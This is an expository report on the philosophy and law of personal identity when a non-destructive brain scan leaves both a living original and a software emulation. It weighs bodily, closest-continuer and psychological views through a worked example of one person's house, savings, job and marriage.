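# Competing claims of a surviving original and its non-destructive brain emulation

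## One scan, two claimants

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. A scanner would record the brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its working, and the resulting program, an emulation, would have that person's memories, character and intentions. Futurist writers often call the process mind uploading. Much of the philosophical writing about it concerns whether a person whose brain is destroyed by the scan survives as the program. If the scan is harmless, the original person and the emulation both exist afterwards. They remember the same past and go by the same name, and both may claim the property the person owned before the scan.

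Writers on the subject give four main answers to who would then have a right to what: the biological person keeps everything, both are equal successors, the two legally remain one person, or an agreement the person made before the scan decides the matter. In this report, the *scanned person* is the one person who existed before the scan. The *original* is the living biological person after it, with the same body and brain. The *emulation* is the software. An *entitlement* is any claim, right or status that the scanned person held, such as a bank balance, a vote or a marriage.

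### What a scan would have to record

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction between simulation and emulation that the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a diary. The model can copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters in a dispute about property and marriage, because rejecting the claim of a chatbot trained on someone's letters requires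 no theory of personal identity. An emulation's claim is harder to reject because it also has memories that the person never recorded.

It also matters whether the emulation is conscious. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two camps. Biological theorists hold that only biological systems can be conscious, while functionalists hold that any system with the right causal organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness any better than how silicon could. If the biological theorists are right, the emulation is only an elaborate recording and the original has no rival. The dispute over entitlements becomes serious only if the functionalists are right, so writers on it generally assume that the emulation is conscious.

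Every existing brain map detailed enough to show synapses, the junctions between neurons, comes from dead tissue. Technicians chemically preserve the brain, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. A *destructive scan* of a person would use this process on a vast scale and leave no surviving original to make a competing claim. A *non-destructive scan* would have to get the same information from a living brain without harming the person. Chalmers mentions two possible methods. Tiny devices might attach to neurons one at a time and learn their behaviour without replacing them, or a much finer successor to functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, might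 record neurons and synapses from outside. He added that no such imaging technology was on the horizon.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 percent of the whole. It holds roughly 16,000 identified cells, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked the tracing of 104 neurons. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. An emulation also needs recordings of activity in living neurons. The most complete recording that distinguishes individual cells covers about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's neurons at once.

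The news of 2026 has not changed this much. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses, walking and grooming in a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections in response to experience. A person emulated with that defect might remember her life before the scan but nothing after it. Stanford University does plan to study living volunteers, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). It intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The scans are harmless, but they measure blood oxygen and magnetic signals, not single neurons, so a model trained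 on them would be closer to a simulation than an emulation.

A non-destructive scan would still need far finer resolution. According to the notes for a podcast episode, Prosthetic Gods' *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, an MRI scanner in a US government project has mapped brain connections down to a single micron. Even if that figure is right, it is some 25 times coarser than the roughly 40 nanometres at which X-ray microscopes have picked out individual synapses in the laboratory. The scan would also need to capture chemistry, such as which transmitters and receptors are at each synapse, because wiring alone does not determine how strongly one neuron drives another. It would probably also need to record the activity of a large share of the brain's some 86 billion neurons, unless there were a reliable way to work out that activity from structure, which nobody has. Zanichelli and colleagues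 expect cell-by-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. Imaging a dead brain can also take years, which is not possible with a living one. A non-destructive scan, which would leave two claimants, therefore looks more remote than a destructive one.

### Exactly alike, or one and the same

Both claimants will say, "I am the person who went in for the scan." Whether both can be right depends on what "the same person" means. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) uses white billiard balls to distinguish two senses of "the same". Two balls that are exactly alike are *qualitatively identical*, but they are still two balls. If somebody paints one of them red, it is no longer exactly like it was before, but it is still the same ball, so it is *numerically identical* with the earlier one. People often mix these senses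 in ordinary speech. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit gives the example of people saying that a woman is no longer the same person since her accident. They mean that she is still the same woman but her character has changed.

Chalmers illustrates the difference between exact likeness and numerical identity by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would think and feel just as he does, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Ownership seems to depend on numerical identity. A stranger who happened to be exactly like a householder would not own half her house. An emulation's claim has some weight because its memories were caused by the scanned person's, but exact likeness alone is not enough to establish that claim.

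Nor can both parties be numerically identical with the scanned person. Numerical identity obeys fixed rules, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* sets out. If A is B, then B is A. If A is B and B is C, then A is C; this is *transitivity*. And if A is B, then A and B have the same properties. The argument then goes:

1. Suppose that the original is the scanned person.
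2. Suppose that the emulation is also the scanned person.
3. Identity runs in both directions, so from 2, the scanned person is the emulation.
4. From 1 and 3, by transitivity, the original is the emulation.
5. But the original is not the emulation. One may be asleep at home while the other is awake on a server, and if someone pinches the first, the second feels nothing.
6. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

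The theories differ over what to reject. A philosopher can reject 2 and hold that only the original is the scanned person. Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory does this by identifying the earlier person with whichever later candidate continues that person most closely. A philosopher can also reject both 1 and 2, or reject step 5 and hold that there is a single person with two bodies, or with one body and a server. Another option is to deny that "the scanned person" ever referred to just one individual. On the *multiple occupancy view*, two people shared the body all along and separated at the scan. An heir can own a dead woman's house without being her, so each of these positions needs a further premise connecting identity with entitlement to settle who gets the savings.

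### My Division and the Branch-Line Case

Philosophers call a case *fission* if one person continues as two later people, in whatever way the philosopher thinks important. Parfit describes two such cases that bear on the scan, and they are not alike.

In the first, My Division, Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. An accident has ruined his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's healthy body. Two people wake up, and each of them believes that he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life and has Parfit's character. Real patients have survived the loss of one hemisphere, so either half on its own looks like enough to keep a person going. (Parfit concedes that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain without damage, and thinks the case instructive anyway.)

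He may be neither of the two men, only the first, only the second, or both. "Neither" sounds wrong because one successful transplant would have saved him, and it is odd that a second success should kill him. Choosing the first or the second is arbitrary, since each has exactly what the other has. "Both" either faces the argument from transitivity or requires that the two men together make up one person, which Parfit thinks stretches the idea of a person too far. Parfit settles on "neither" as the best description but argues that it hardly matters, since each man stands to the original in the relation that makes survival worth wanting.

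The other case involves a machine for travelling to Mars. It records the state of every cell in the traveller's body, destroys the body, and sends the record by radio to Mars, where a second machine builds a replica out of new matter. The traveller has used it many times. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner now takes the record without destroying the body, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars over a video link. He then learns that the new scanner has damaged his heart and that he has a few days to live. The replica tries to comfort him over the link, telling him that he loves the traveller's wife, will help to bring up the children, and will finish the book the traveller is writing, since he has all the drafts and intentions for it.

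Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. Because the two lives overlap, he says, we may conclude that the traveller and the replica are two people, qualitatively but not numerically identical. He also notes that people who had been happy with the ordinary machine may begin to wonder why the replica should be the traveller when he dies in the scan, if it is somebody else when he survives.

A non-destructive scan resembles the Branch-Line Case. The original keeps the old body and brain, while the emulation begins as a copied pattern in new material. In My Division, every reason for favouring one man is equally a reason for favouring the other, so a judge dividing the estate could only split it or toss a coin. After a non-destructive scan, the judge could cite the original's unbroken bodily history, which the emulation lacks. Arguing for equal shares because a choice between the two would be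 arbitrary therefore relies on a premise that holds in My Division but not here.

But the original has no clear advantage if what carries a person forward is *psychological continuity*, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character, because the two parties have about the same amount of it when they wake. Someone who thinks that only psychology counts will see the scan as another case of My Division and treat the difference in bodies as a detail, while someone who thinks that a person is a living organism will see one woman and a copy. In a case Chalmers describes, a scan of Dave leaves BioDave in the flesh and DigiDave in the computer. Chalmers reports that people commonly find it natural to hold that BioDave has rights to Dave's possessions and friends and that DigiDave does not. He allows that DigiDave presumably has some rights, but does not say which.

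Parfit's story is also gentler than the scan because his traveller is dying. The replica will take over the wife, the children and the book after he dies, so the two claims come one after the other and hardly compete. If the traveller's heart were healthy and both had forty more years to live, the replica's kind promise to look after the family would start to sound like a threat.

My Division corresponds to a different kind of emulation case, in which a technician runs the file from a destructive scan twice. The two resulting emulations have equal claims to be the dead person's continuation, just as the two resulting people do in My Division.

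### What Ruth owns, and what she is

Suppose Ruth has a non-destructive scan on a Monday. She owns a $400,000 house, has $300,000 in savings and owes $100,000, so her net worth is $600,000. She has a job, a husband, a child, a bank account and an email account. On Tuesday morning the original wakes up at home and the emulation on a server. Both remember choosing the house and know the passwords, and each is sincere when she says she is Ruth.

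Her entitlements fall into four kinds, according to what happens when a second person claims them.

| Kind | Ruth's examples | With two claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible | Her net wealth of $600,000 | Each can have a part, and each part is smaller than the whole |
| Indivisible | Her job, her vote, the authority to sign as Ruth | One holder at a time, unless somebody changes the rules |
| Copyable | Old emails, photographs, passwords, professional knowledge | Both can have all of it |
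| Personal | Her marriage, her place in her child's life, her friendships | Much depends on the husband, the child and the friends |

Ruth's money is the easy part to divide, at least arithmetically. The house can't usefully be split, but one claimant could take it along with the debt, for a net $300,000, and the other could take the $300,000 in savings. The lender may object, because it agreed to lend to a woman who had both the house and the savings, and it would probably want both claimants to be liable.

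Other things belong to more than one kind. The bank account combines a password, which both already have, a balance, which they could split, and the power to give instructions in Ruth's name, which becomes nearly useless to the bank if both use it and disagree. Both can read the email archive without loss to either, but a friend who writes to Ruth next week means to reach one of them and may not know which. A marriage is personal, since it depends on what the husband wants, and it is also indivisible in any country that allows only one spouse at a time.

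*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the moral problems of brain emulation, from the suffering of virtual animals to the treatment of human copies. In an interview about the paper, Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg described the legal problems that would follow if somebody made several copies of one person. He asked whether a contract applies to both parties when one of its signatories splits in two. Ruth's employer could get two workers for one salary, owe two salaries for one vacancy, or have to choose between candidates with the same references. Sandberg also asked what happens to marriages, and whether every copy is guilty of what the person did before the copying. If Ruth committed a fraud last year, the original and the emulation both remember committing it. A two-year prison sentence can't be divided between them the way savings can, because one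 year each looks too lenient and two years each punishes one fraud twice. Sandberg added that copies would be obvious witnesses at a trial because they know so much about each other.

Voting troubles him for another reason. If copying is easy and every copy has a vote, a candidate's supporters can gain votes by copying themselves. Making all the copies of one person share a single vote would prevent this, but an emulation that has lived its own life for twenty years, and has come to disagree with the original about nearly everything, would still have to share a vote with the original.

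Sandberg asked whether copies begin with equal shares of property, and whether an inactive backup gets a share too. Equal shares would give each of Ruth's two claimants $300,000. If the clinic also keeps a backup file that has never been run, and the file counts, each share drops to $200,000. Most people would presumably refuse the file a share, but they would then need to explain what the running emulation has that the file lacks, and whether the emulation loses its share when someone pauses it.

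Sandberg left all of this open and called the issues entertaining to speculate about. He asked, "Do copies start out with equal shares of the original's property?" Much of the later argument divides over what "the original" means. If it means the Ruth of Monday morning, who no longer exists separately from the two women who remember being her, this is a real question. If it means the woman who woke up at home on Tuesday, she already owns the property, and any share the emulation received would be a gift.

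## The view that the original keeps everything

The simplest answer to Ruth's case is that the original keeps everything. She owned the house when she lay down in the scanner on Monday, and she did not sell it, give it away or die. Recording her brain no more transfers her property than taking her photograph does. So on Tuesday the woman at home still has the house, the savings, the job and the marriage. The emulation is a different person who remembers buying the house. The original also still owes the lender $100,000, and if Ruth committed a fraud last year, the original goes to prison for it, not the emulation.

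This view assumes that the surviving original is the scanned person, or that there is a good reason to treat her as that person. Some philosophers argue that she is the same person because she has the same body. Robert Nozick compared the rival candidates and chose the one that most closely continued the earlier person. A banker might favour the original without settling the question of identity, because doing so causes the least trouble.

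### The same body

Harold Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, a survey of the main theories, starts with the one he thinks would occur to almost anybody. On the *bodily criterion*, a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if she has the same body. The body's matter can change, as an oak tree's does, so long as it changes gradually. By this criterion the original is Ruth and the emulation is not, because only the original has the body that went into the scanner. Noonan points out that in everyday life nobody questions whether someone with the same body is the same person.

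Most philosophers gave up the bodily criterion because of imaginary brain transplants. In a case from Sydney Shoemaker, surgeons put Mr Brown's brain into Mr Robinson's skull. The man who wakes up, "Brownson", has Robinson's body but Brown's memories and character, and most philosophers who consider the case conclude that he is Brown. Perhaps, then, only the brain has to survive. But people can live with one hemisphere, so perhaps a person survives if enough of the brain remains to be the brain of a living person. Noonan calls this last the *physical criterion*. The original meets all three criteria because she still has her whole body and brain.

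If the brain matters more than the left knee, that is presumably because it carries memory and character. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a device that draws the information out of a man's brain, stores it while surgeons make repairs, and then puts it back. Afterwards the man remembers his past, rather than having learned it afresh as he would from his old diary. Now suppose that the repairs require a new brain, and the device puts the information into that one. Williams thought that we should still count him as the same man. Noonan argues that anyone who valued the brain only for what it carried has no convincing way to disagree. Williams's device is similar to the clinic's scanner, so a defender of the original can't dismiss the emulation just because its memories were stored for a while.

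She can avoid this argument by denying that psychology ever mattered. According to *animalism*, each of us is a human organism, and, as Madden (2024) writes in *Personal Identity and the Self*, psychology is irrelevant to whether an organism persists. The emulation isn't a living animal, so it can't be Ruth however good its memories are. This fits how people ordinarily think about ownership. A woman with advanced dementia still owns her house, even if her daughter remembers more about the purchase than she does. If the original woke with total amnesia, an animalist would still leave her all of the $600,000.

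Animalists also argue from the number of thinkers. If a person is not an animal, then wherever a person is thinking, an animal with the same brain is thinking the same thoughts. There would then be two thinkers, and neither could be sure which one it was. Noonan replies that the animal can think "I", but the word refers to the person, so the thought "I am a person" is true whichever of them thinks it. Madden discusses two difficult cases for animalism, conjoined twins and patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the hemispheres. Both suggest that one organism might support two subjects of experience. A strict rule of one owner per organism could treat some conjoined twins as a single owner.

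In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber gives a reason to favour the original that doesn't depend on her being biological. A thing that lasts over time causes its own later states. A rock, for example, is round today largely because it was round yesterday. Philosophers call this *immanent causation*, and Weber thinks ordinary objects need a good deal of it to persist. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust and somebody later arranged the dust exactly as before, the result would be a replica, because the old statue did not cause the new one in the right way.

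Weber was answering Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argue that the speed of replacement can't matter. At a thousand neurons a second, swapping every neuron for a silicon one would take about a thousand days. If the process were sped up little by little until the whole brain changed in an instant, there would seem to be no speed at which the person would suddenly cease to exist. Weber replies that speed matters because the old brain keeps shaping what comes next in a slow replacement but hardly does in a sudden one. He concludes that a person could reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement but not a scan followed by a copy.

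Weber is thinking of destructive scans, but his point is even easier to apply to Ruth. The state of the original's brain on Tuesday results from the state of that same brain on Monday, while the emulation got its state from a scanner and a file. Weber's view allows for a silicon brain, so if Ruth had replaced her neurons with silicon ones over three years, she could presumably have kept the house.

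Animalism and Weber's theory both imply that if the emulation isn't Ruth when the original survives, it isn't Ruth when the original dies either. Many people interested in uploading will dislike this. It means that a terminally ill man who pays for a destructive scan is paying for his own death and a copy, and that his estate should go to his heirs. Some people might want to deny the emulation any part of Ruth's house while she is alive but still count it as Ruth if the scan had killed her, and Nozick's theory allows both.

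### Nozick's closest continuer theory

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick proposed that a later person is the same person as an earlier one if she continues the earlier person closely enough and more closely than anyone else does.

1. The candidate's features must causally depend on the earlier person's. A stranger who matches Ruth by coincidence doesn't continue her at all.
2. The candidate must be close enough to the earlier person to pass a threshold. If nobody passes it, the earlier person no longer exists.
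3. Closeness has several dimensions, including bodily and psychological continuity, and these carry different weights. For persons, Nozick gave psychology a great deal of weight.
4. The winner must be significantly closer than any rival. If two candidates are about equally close, neither is the earlier person, who has therefore ceased to exist.

Made-up numbers can show how this works. Let *b* be the weight on the body and 1 − *b* the weight on psychology. The original scores 1 on both, so her total is always 1. The emulation scores 0 for the body and perhaps 0.98 for psychology, since no scan is likely to be perfect. Its total is therefore 0.98 × (1 − *b*). Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a lead of less than 0.05 is too small to count.

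| Scan | Weight on the body | Original | Emulation | Who is Ruth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.50 | – | 0.49 | Nobody, since the emulation misses the threshold |
| Fatal | 0.20 | – | 0.78 | The emulation |
| Harmless | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.78 | The original |
| Harmless | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 | Nobody, since the two tie |

When both exist, the original does at least as well as the emulation on body and on mind, so she cannot fall behind however the two are weighted. That makes her case stronger than either side's in the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, where a shipowner replaces his ship plank by plank and a rival builds a second ship from the old planks. The first ship has the continuous history and the second has the original timber. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, says that if the two dimensions count equally, neither ship is the original. Ruth's emulation has neither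 advantage, because it is more like a ship built from drawings, in new wood, while the old one is still at sea.

Nozick also considered a case in which a surgeon moves one hemisphere of a man's brain into another body and leaves the other hemisphere where it was, and both resulting people have the man's full psychology. Nozick thought the one with the original body seemed closer to the man, because more of him was physically the same. Ruth's original has kept both hemispheres, so on his reasoning she should have an even stronger claim to be Ruth.

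In the last row of the table, bodies count for almost nothing, so the original's lead is too small for her to win. On the theory, Ruth has then ceased to exist and both women are new people. Taken literally, that would leave the house without a living owner. According to Cooper, Nozick let each person set her own weights, within limits, and change them during her life. Someone who pays for an upload probably cares less about her body than most people do, so this outcome isn't a remote possibility. After the scan, the original may also decide that her body is essential, while the emulation decides that it never mattered. A court would have to find out what weights Ruth held on Monday, and she may never have thought about it.

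Nozick did not think a tie was as bad as death. He thought it would be unreasonable to pay a large sum to eliminate one of the two candidates, even though on his theory that would save the payer's life. He suggested that people care about the nearest thing to themselves that actually exists, and in a tie both candidates qualify. He called this seeing them through "Platonic glasses". Parfit answered that it was wishful thinking, which might be satisfying but was no reason to believe anything. Noonan complained that Nozick merely restated the concern he was supposed to explain. In any case, Ruth's concern for both women might lead her to provide for both, but it wouldn't by itself make either of them the owner of the house.

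Nozick's theory also has a version on which the original could lose outright. The version above, which he called *local*, can favour a candidate who dies soon afterwards. His *global* version considers each candidate's whole later life and tends to favour the one that lasts longer, because he thought it unfair that somebody should be "doomed by an echo of his former self". In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, the traveller on Earth has only days to live, so on the global version he is probably the echo, and the replica on Mars is the man who pressed the button. If a bus kills Ruth's original on Friday and the emulation runs for two hundred years, the emulation may turn out to have been Ruth since Monday. The same could happen without an accident, since software could outlast a body. Anyone who defends the original with Nozick's theory should therefore use the local version, because a land registry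 can't wait two centuries to record an owner.

### Owning oneself

Nozick was also a leading libertarian, and libertarians commonly start from *self-ownership*, the principle that each person owns herself. Dominiak (2017), in *Libertarianizm i teoria tożsamości*, asks whether the closest continuer theory can serve as a basis for self-ownership. His premise is that an owner must be distinct from what she owns. On the *wide* version of the principle, a person owns both her body and her mind, so she must be something more than either. Dominiak reads Nozick as denying this, because on the closest continuer theory a person is only certain psychological or bodily relations, plus the condition that no rival is closer.

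On the *narrow* principle, she owns only her body. Its defenders, such as Hans-Hermann Hoppe and Stephan Kinsella, hold that property rights exist to settle conflicts over scarce things. Someone whose idea is taken still has it, unlike someone whose car is stolen. Dominiak concludes that Nozick's theory fits the narrow principle but not the wide one. Feser's *Personal Identity and Self-Ownership* (2005) had rejected the theory as a basis for self-ownership. According to Dominiak, this was partly because puzzle cases such as fission leave property rights insecure.

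On the narrow principle, Ruth's original owns her body. She can't complain that the emulation has taken her memories, since she still has them. Having those memories doesn't give the emulation a share of anything, just as knowing the password to an account doesn't make someone its owner.

But if the body is only something Ruth owns, it is odd that having it should decide which of the two women is Ruth. Cooper would also dispute Dominiak's reading, because he thinks Nozick's self builds and defines itself and is more than its weighted dimensions. Owning a body also doesn't by itself establish ownership of a house. The usual link is John Locke's claim that a person owns the labour of her body and the work of her hands, and the original's hands did the work that paid for the house. But the emulation can cite Locke too, because he also had a theory of what makes someone the same person.

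### Whether a third person can make a difference

Williams made the best-known objection to theories like Nozick's in a paper of 1956–57, before Nozick's book appeared. He imagined a man called Charles who claims to be Guy Fawkes. Everything Charles says he remembers fits what historians know about Fawkes, and some of it explains things they had never understood. If this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time. The brothers are two people, so they can't both be Fawkes, and since neither has the better claim, neither is. Williams concluded that Charles isn't Fawkes even when Robert makes no such claim, because nothing about Robert could affect how Charles is related to a man who died in 1606.

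Noonan calls the assumption behind this the *only x and y principle*. Under this principle, whether a later individual *y* is an earlier individual *x* can depend only on facts about *x* and *y* and how they are related. The closest continuer theory violates it. In the two middle rows of the table, the emulation is exactly the same, down to its file, server and first thoughts. Yet under the theory, the emulation is Ruth and owns the $400,000 house if the original's heart stops in the scanner, and otherwise it is someone else and has no right to enter.

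The philosopher David Wiggins objected that a theory like this lets us say of the losing candidate that it would have been the original if its rival had not existed. He found that absurd, since a thing can't have been a different thing. Nozick avoided this problem by treating a person as a series of temporal stages, like the frames of a film. The rivals are stages, and the question is which of them belong to Ruth's life. The stage on the server could belong to Ruth's life if the scan is fatal and to somebody else's if it isn't, so no person has to be a different person.

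Noonan accepts that this answers Wiggins but thinks it leads to something just as absurd. The person on the server is someone new if the scan is harmless, but is Ruth if the scan is fatal, in which case the new person never exists. So we could truthfully tell the emulation, "You're lucky that the other woman survived, because otherwise you would never have existed." Yet everything on the server would have happened just as it did if the scan had been fatal. The original's survival affects the emulation only as Socrates is affected when young Theaetetus outgrows him, making him the shorter man without changing him. That kind of difference doesn't seem enough to bring a person into existence. Noonan considers this argument conclusive by itself.

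Nozick's main evidence on the other side was a story about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria and Germany. Suppose the Circle had twenty members, three of whom reached Istanbul and kept meeting. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead and announce that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others have been meeting in America all along, and they readily agree that the American group is the Circle and that they are an offshoot. Whether the Istanbul group was the Circle seems to have depended on what was happening in America. Noonan replies that the Istanbul group claimed a title in 1943 and learned in 1945 that its claim had been wrong. We don't have to add that the same thing would have gone to Istanbul in one case and to America in the other.

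This reply helps the original, because ownership of a house is also a matter of title. Titles often depend on third parties. A younger brother may inherit a farm only if there is no elder one, and nobody thinks this makes his identity depend on his brother. A legislature could enact that a scanned person's entitlements belong to her closest surviving continuer, and Williams's objection wouldn't apply. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, insists that Nozick's theory is a metaphysical theory and not merely a practical notion of a person, but the practical notion is enough to decide who gets the house.

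It does weaken her position, though, because she would now keep everything under a rule that a different legislature could write differently. The emulation could ask why being somewhat closer should earn the whole estate rather than just a larger share. Inheritance by the eldest son worked in much the same way, and most countries have abandoned it.

A defender of the original who wants to keep the only x and y principle can return to animalism or Weber's view and accept that the emulation would not have been Ruth in any circumstances. Noonan keeps the principle by holding that every sufficiently strong line of psychological continuity is the life of some person, whatever else exists. This does not help the defender, because it implies that the emulation's life also began long before the scan.

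### The stream of consciousness

Many people would give a more personal reason for siding with the original. Ruth lies awake in the scanner, looking at the ceiling, and she is still looking at it when the scan ends. They would say that her stream of consciousness stayed where it was, so whoever woke up on the server must be someone else.

Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, argues that this view is circular. People usually say, "You won't find yourself in the computer. You'll go on seeing the room through your own eyes." But calling the woman in the room "you" assumes that she is Ruth. Without that assumption, one woman will feel that she stayed and another will feel that she moved, and anyone who believes only the first needs a reason.

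The original's unbroken view of the room is not a good enough reason for her to keep everything. Parents carry sleeping children from the car to their beds, and the children wake up somewhere else without becoming different children. Somebody who puts on a virtual reality headset seems to jump to another place while wide awake. The clinic could even reverse the usual experiences by fitting the original with a headset that changes the scene halfway through the scan and giving the emulation a simulated view of the same ceiling. The emulation would then have the smooth experience and the original the sudden jump, but hardly anyone would give the emulation the house for that reason. Wiley concludes that neither woman could be sure from her own experience which one she was.

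Ruth's train of thought is no reason to favour the original either. Suppose Ruth has thoughts A, B and C before the copying takes effect. The original and the emulation then each have a thought D, which follows from C as naturally in one as in the other. People who call the emulation a mere copy usually admit this, since they say it will feel that it is Ruth and be mistaken.

Some defenders say that the brain stays active enough, even in sleep or under anaesthetic, to keep the stream going. Wiley answers with cases of patients who became extremely cold. Surgeons sometimes chill people deeply for heart operations, and a few people have revived after drowning in icy water. Neurons stop firing below about 21°C, and some of these patients have fallen below 14°C. In the record case, by Wiley's account, none of a woman's neurons fired for an hour, yet nobody thinks that she was replaced by someone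 else when she was warmed up.

Wiley's case against the stream is convincing, but it helps the emulation's claim less than he suggests. The sleeping child, the headset wearer and the chilled patient all keep the same brain throughout. An animalist can accept that the patient is the same person, because the organism survived. She also kept her house during the hour when she had no experiences, which suggests that nobody's ownership depends on the stream. Wiley sets bodily continuity and closeness aside, and says that anyone who brings them in at this point is moving the goalposts. That is fair in a debate about one argument, but a judge could consider the stream, bodily continuity and closeness together.

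It also doesn't matter very much that the women couldn't tell which was which. Noonan separates what makes somebody the same person from what counts as evidence that she is. If a hospital mixes up newborn twins, one of them was still born first, even though neither can ever tell which by introspection. Wiley prefers branching identity, the view that both women equally continue the scanned person, but he needs more than the failure of the stream argument to support that view.

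### Leaving things as they are

If the original keeps everything, the people and institutions that deal with Ruth don't have to do anything after the scan, or even know about it. Her lender still has a single debtor, who lives in the mortgaged house and has $700,000 in assets behind a $100,000 loan. Her employer still has her at work, the electoral roll still lists her at the right address, and her child still has a mother at home. Under almost any other rule, people who deal with Ruth would need to find out whether she had an emulation. Since a harmless scan leaves no mark, a cautious bank would have to ask all its customers.

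This is a good reason to let the original keep signing and voting as Ruth and going to work, but a much weaker reason to let her keep all the money. A court could leave her the house, the job and the vote, and order her to pay the emulation $100,000 from savings. Banks and registries routinely handle similar transfers in divorce settlements.

Convenience also favours the original only as long as she keeps living Ruth's life. Suppose she goes abroad the week after the scan, and for five years the emulation does Ruth's job remotely, pays the mortgage and helps the child with homework over a video link. By then the employer, the lender and perhaps the child would find it much less disruptive if the emulation kept Ruth's place. Anyone who thinks the original should still get everything back must argue from her having Ruth's body or from Nozick's theory.

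### What remains for the emulation

Denying the emulation Ruth's property does not settle what it may have of its own. *Copy Rights* (Sandberg, 2001), a short entry in the encyclopedia of the shared science-fiction world Orion's Arm, sketches several legal systems for copied people. In some, a "prime individual" has more rights than the copies. In others, the copies have a right to life, so nobody may delete them against their wishes, but perhaps no right to property.

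Sandberg gave these systems only a sentence or so each, so it is unclear what "no right to property" covers. It might mean that the emulation gets none of Ruth's $600,000 but may keep whatever it earns from Tuesday onwards. Or it might mean that the emulation can never own anything, in which case somebody else would own its wages and its position would be close to slavery. Nothing in the argument for the original supports that second reading. If Ruth keeps the house because she never gave it away, that is no reason for her to own what another conscious person earns next year.

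A bare right to life would also not fully protect the emulation. It needs a computer and electricity, and if it owns nothing, it depends on whoever pays for them, presumably the original or the clinic. Either could pause the program without deleting it, and the emulation might never have another thought. A right to life for software would have to include a right to keep running, and probably some means of paying for it.

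The prime-individual rule would give Ruth's original her vote, her job and her signature, and it could still allow the emulation a bank account. It is unclear what happens when the original dies. The emulation might succeed her as the prime individual and take over the house. But if the two are different people and Ruth's will leaves everything to her husband, the emulation has no claim under the will, even though it would remember writing it.

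A gentler proposal is to treat the emulation as a new person whose maker must look after it. In *How do you deal with multiple instances of a person?*, a thread on the question-and-answer site Codidact, a contributor suggests that a copy should legally be the child of whoever made it. The maker keeps control of all the assets but must make sure the copy has what it needs. The copy can accept an allowance, earn wages for whatever work the maker wanted it for, or leave and support itself. It can inherit if the maker is deleted. If it makes a further copy, it alone is responsible for that one. The contributor had in mind an uploaded man who copies himself after his biological death, but the rule would be easy to extend to a living original.

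On this view, the original Ruth keeps the $600,000 and owes the emulation support. The comparison with a child explains quite well why she owes anything. The emulation didn't ask to exist, and somebody chose to create it knowing that it would need things it couldn't yet provide for itself. Parents owe their children support for much the same reason. Parents also keep their own houses, and a first child has no claim of theft when they have a second.

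Calling the original the emulation's parent because she made it assumes that she alone is the woman who signed the clinic's form, yet the emulation remembers signing it just as clearly. So the proposal can't help to show that the original is Ruth, though it may be a decent way to treat the emulation once we have other reasons to think she is. It also produces a very strange family, in which Ruth's child is the emulation's sibling and Ruth's husband is its stepfather.

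Moreover, a child doesn't remember earning its parents' money, whereas an emulation remembers earning the original's. If Ruth saved her $300,000 over fifteen years by working weekends, her emulation remembers those weekends and the holidays she gave up. This would have mattered to Locke, who thought that a person's past actions are hers because her consciousness reaches back to them, whatever body she now has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* quotes a passage in which he imagines that somebody cuts off his little finger and his consciousness goes with it. He says the finger would then be the same self that was concerned for the whole body yesterday, and would have to own that body's actions. If a finger could own those actions, an emulation could presumably own Ruth's.

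The original might answer that the emulation never had hands to work with. Wiley answers a similar objection about someone who remembers standing at the Grand Canyon. The upload's eyes never took in the light from the rocks, but the molecules that did are no longer in the original's eyes either, because bodies keep replacing their matter. This reply isn't quite enough, because an animalist will say that the organism survives those replacements and that the emulation was never part of the organism.

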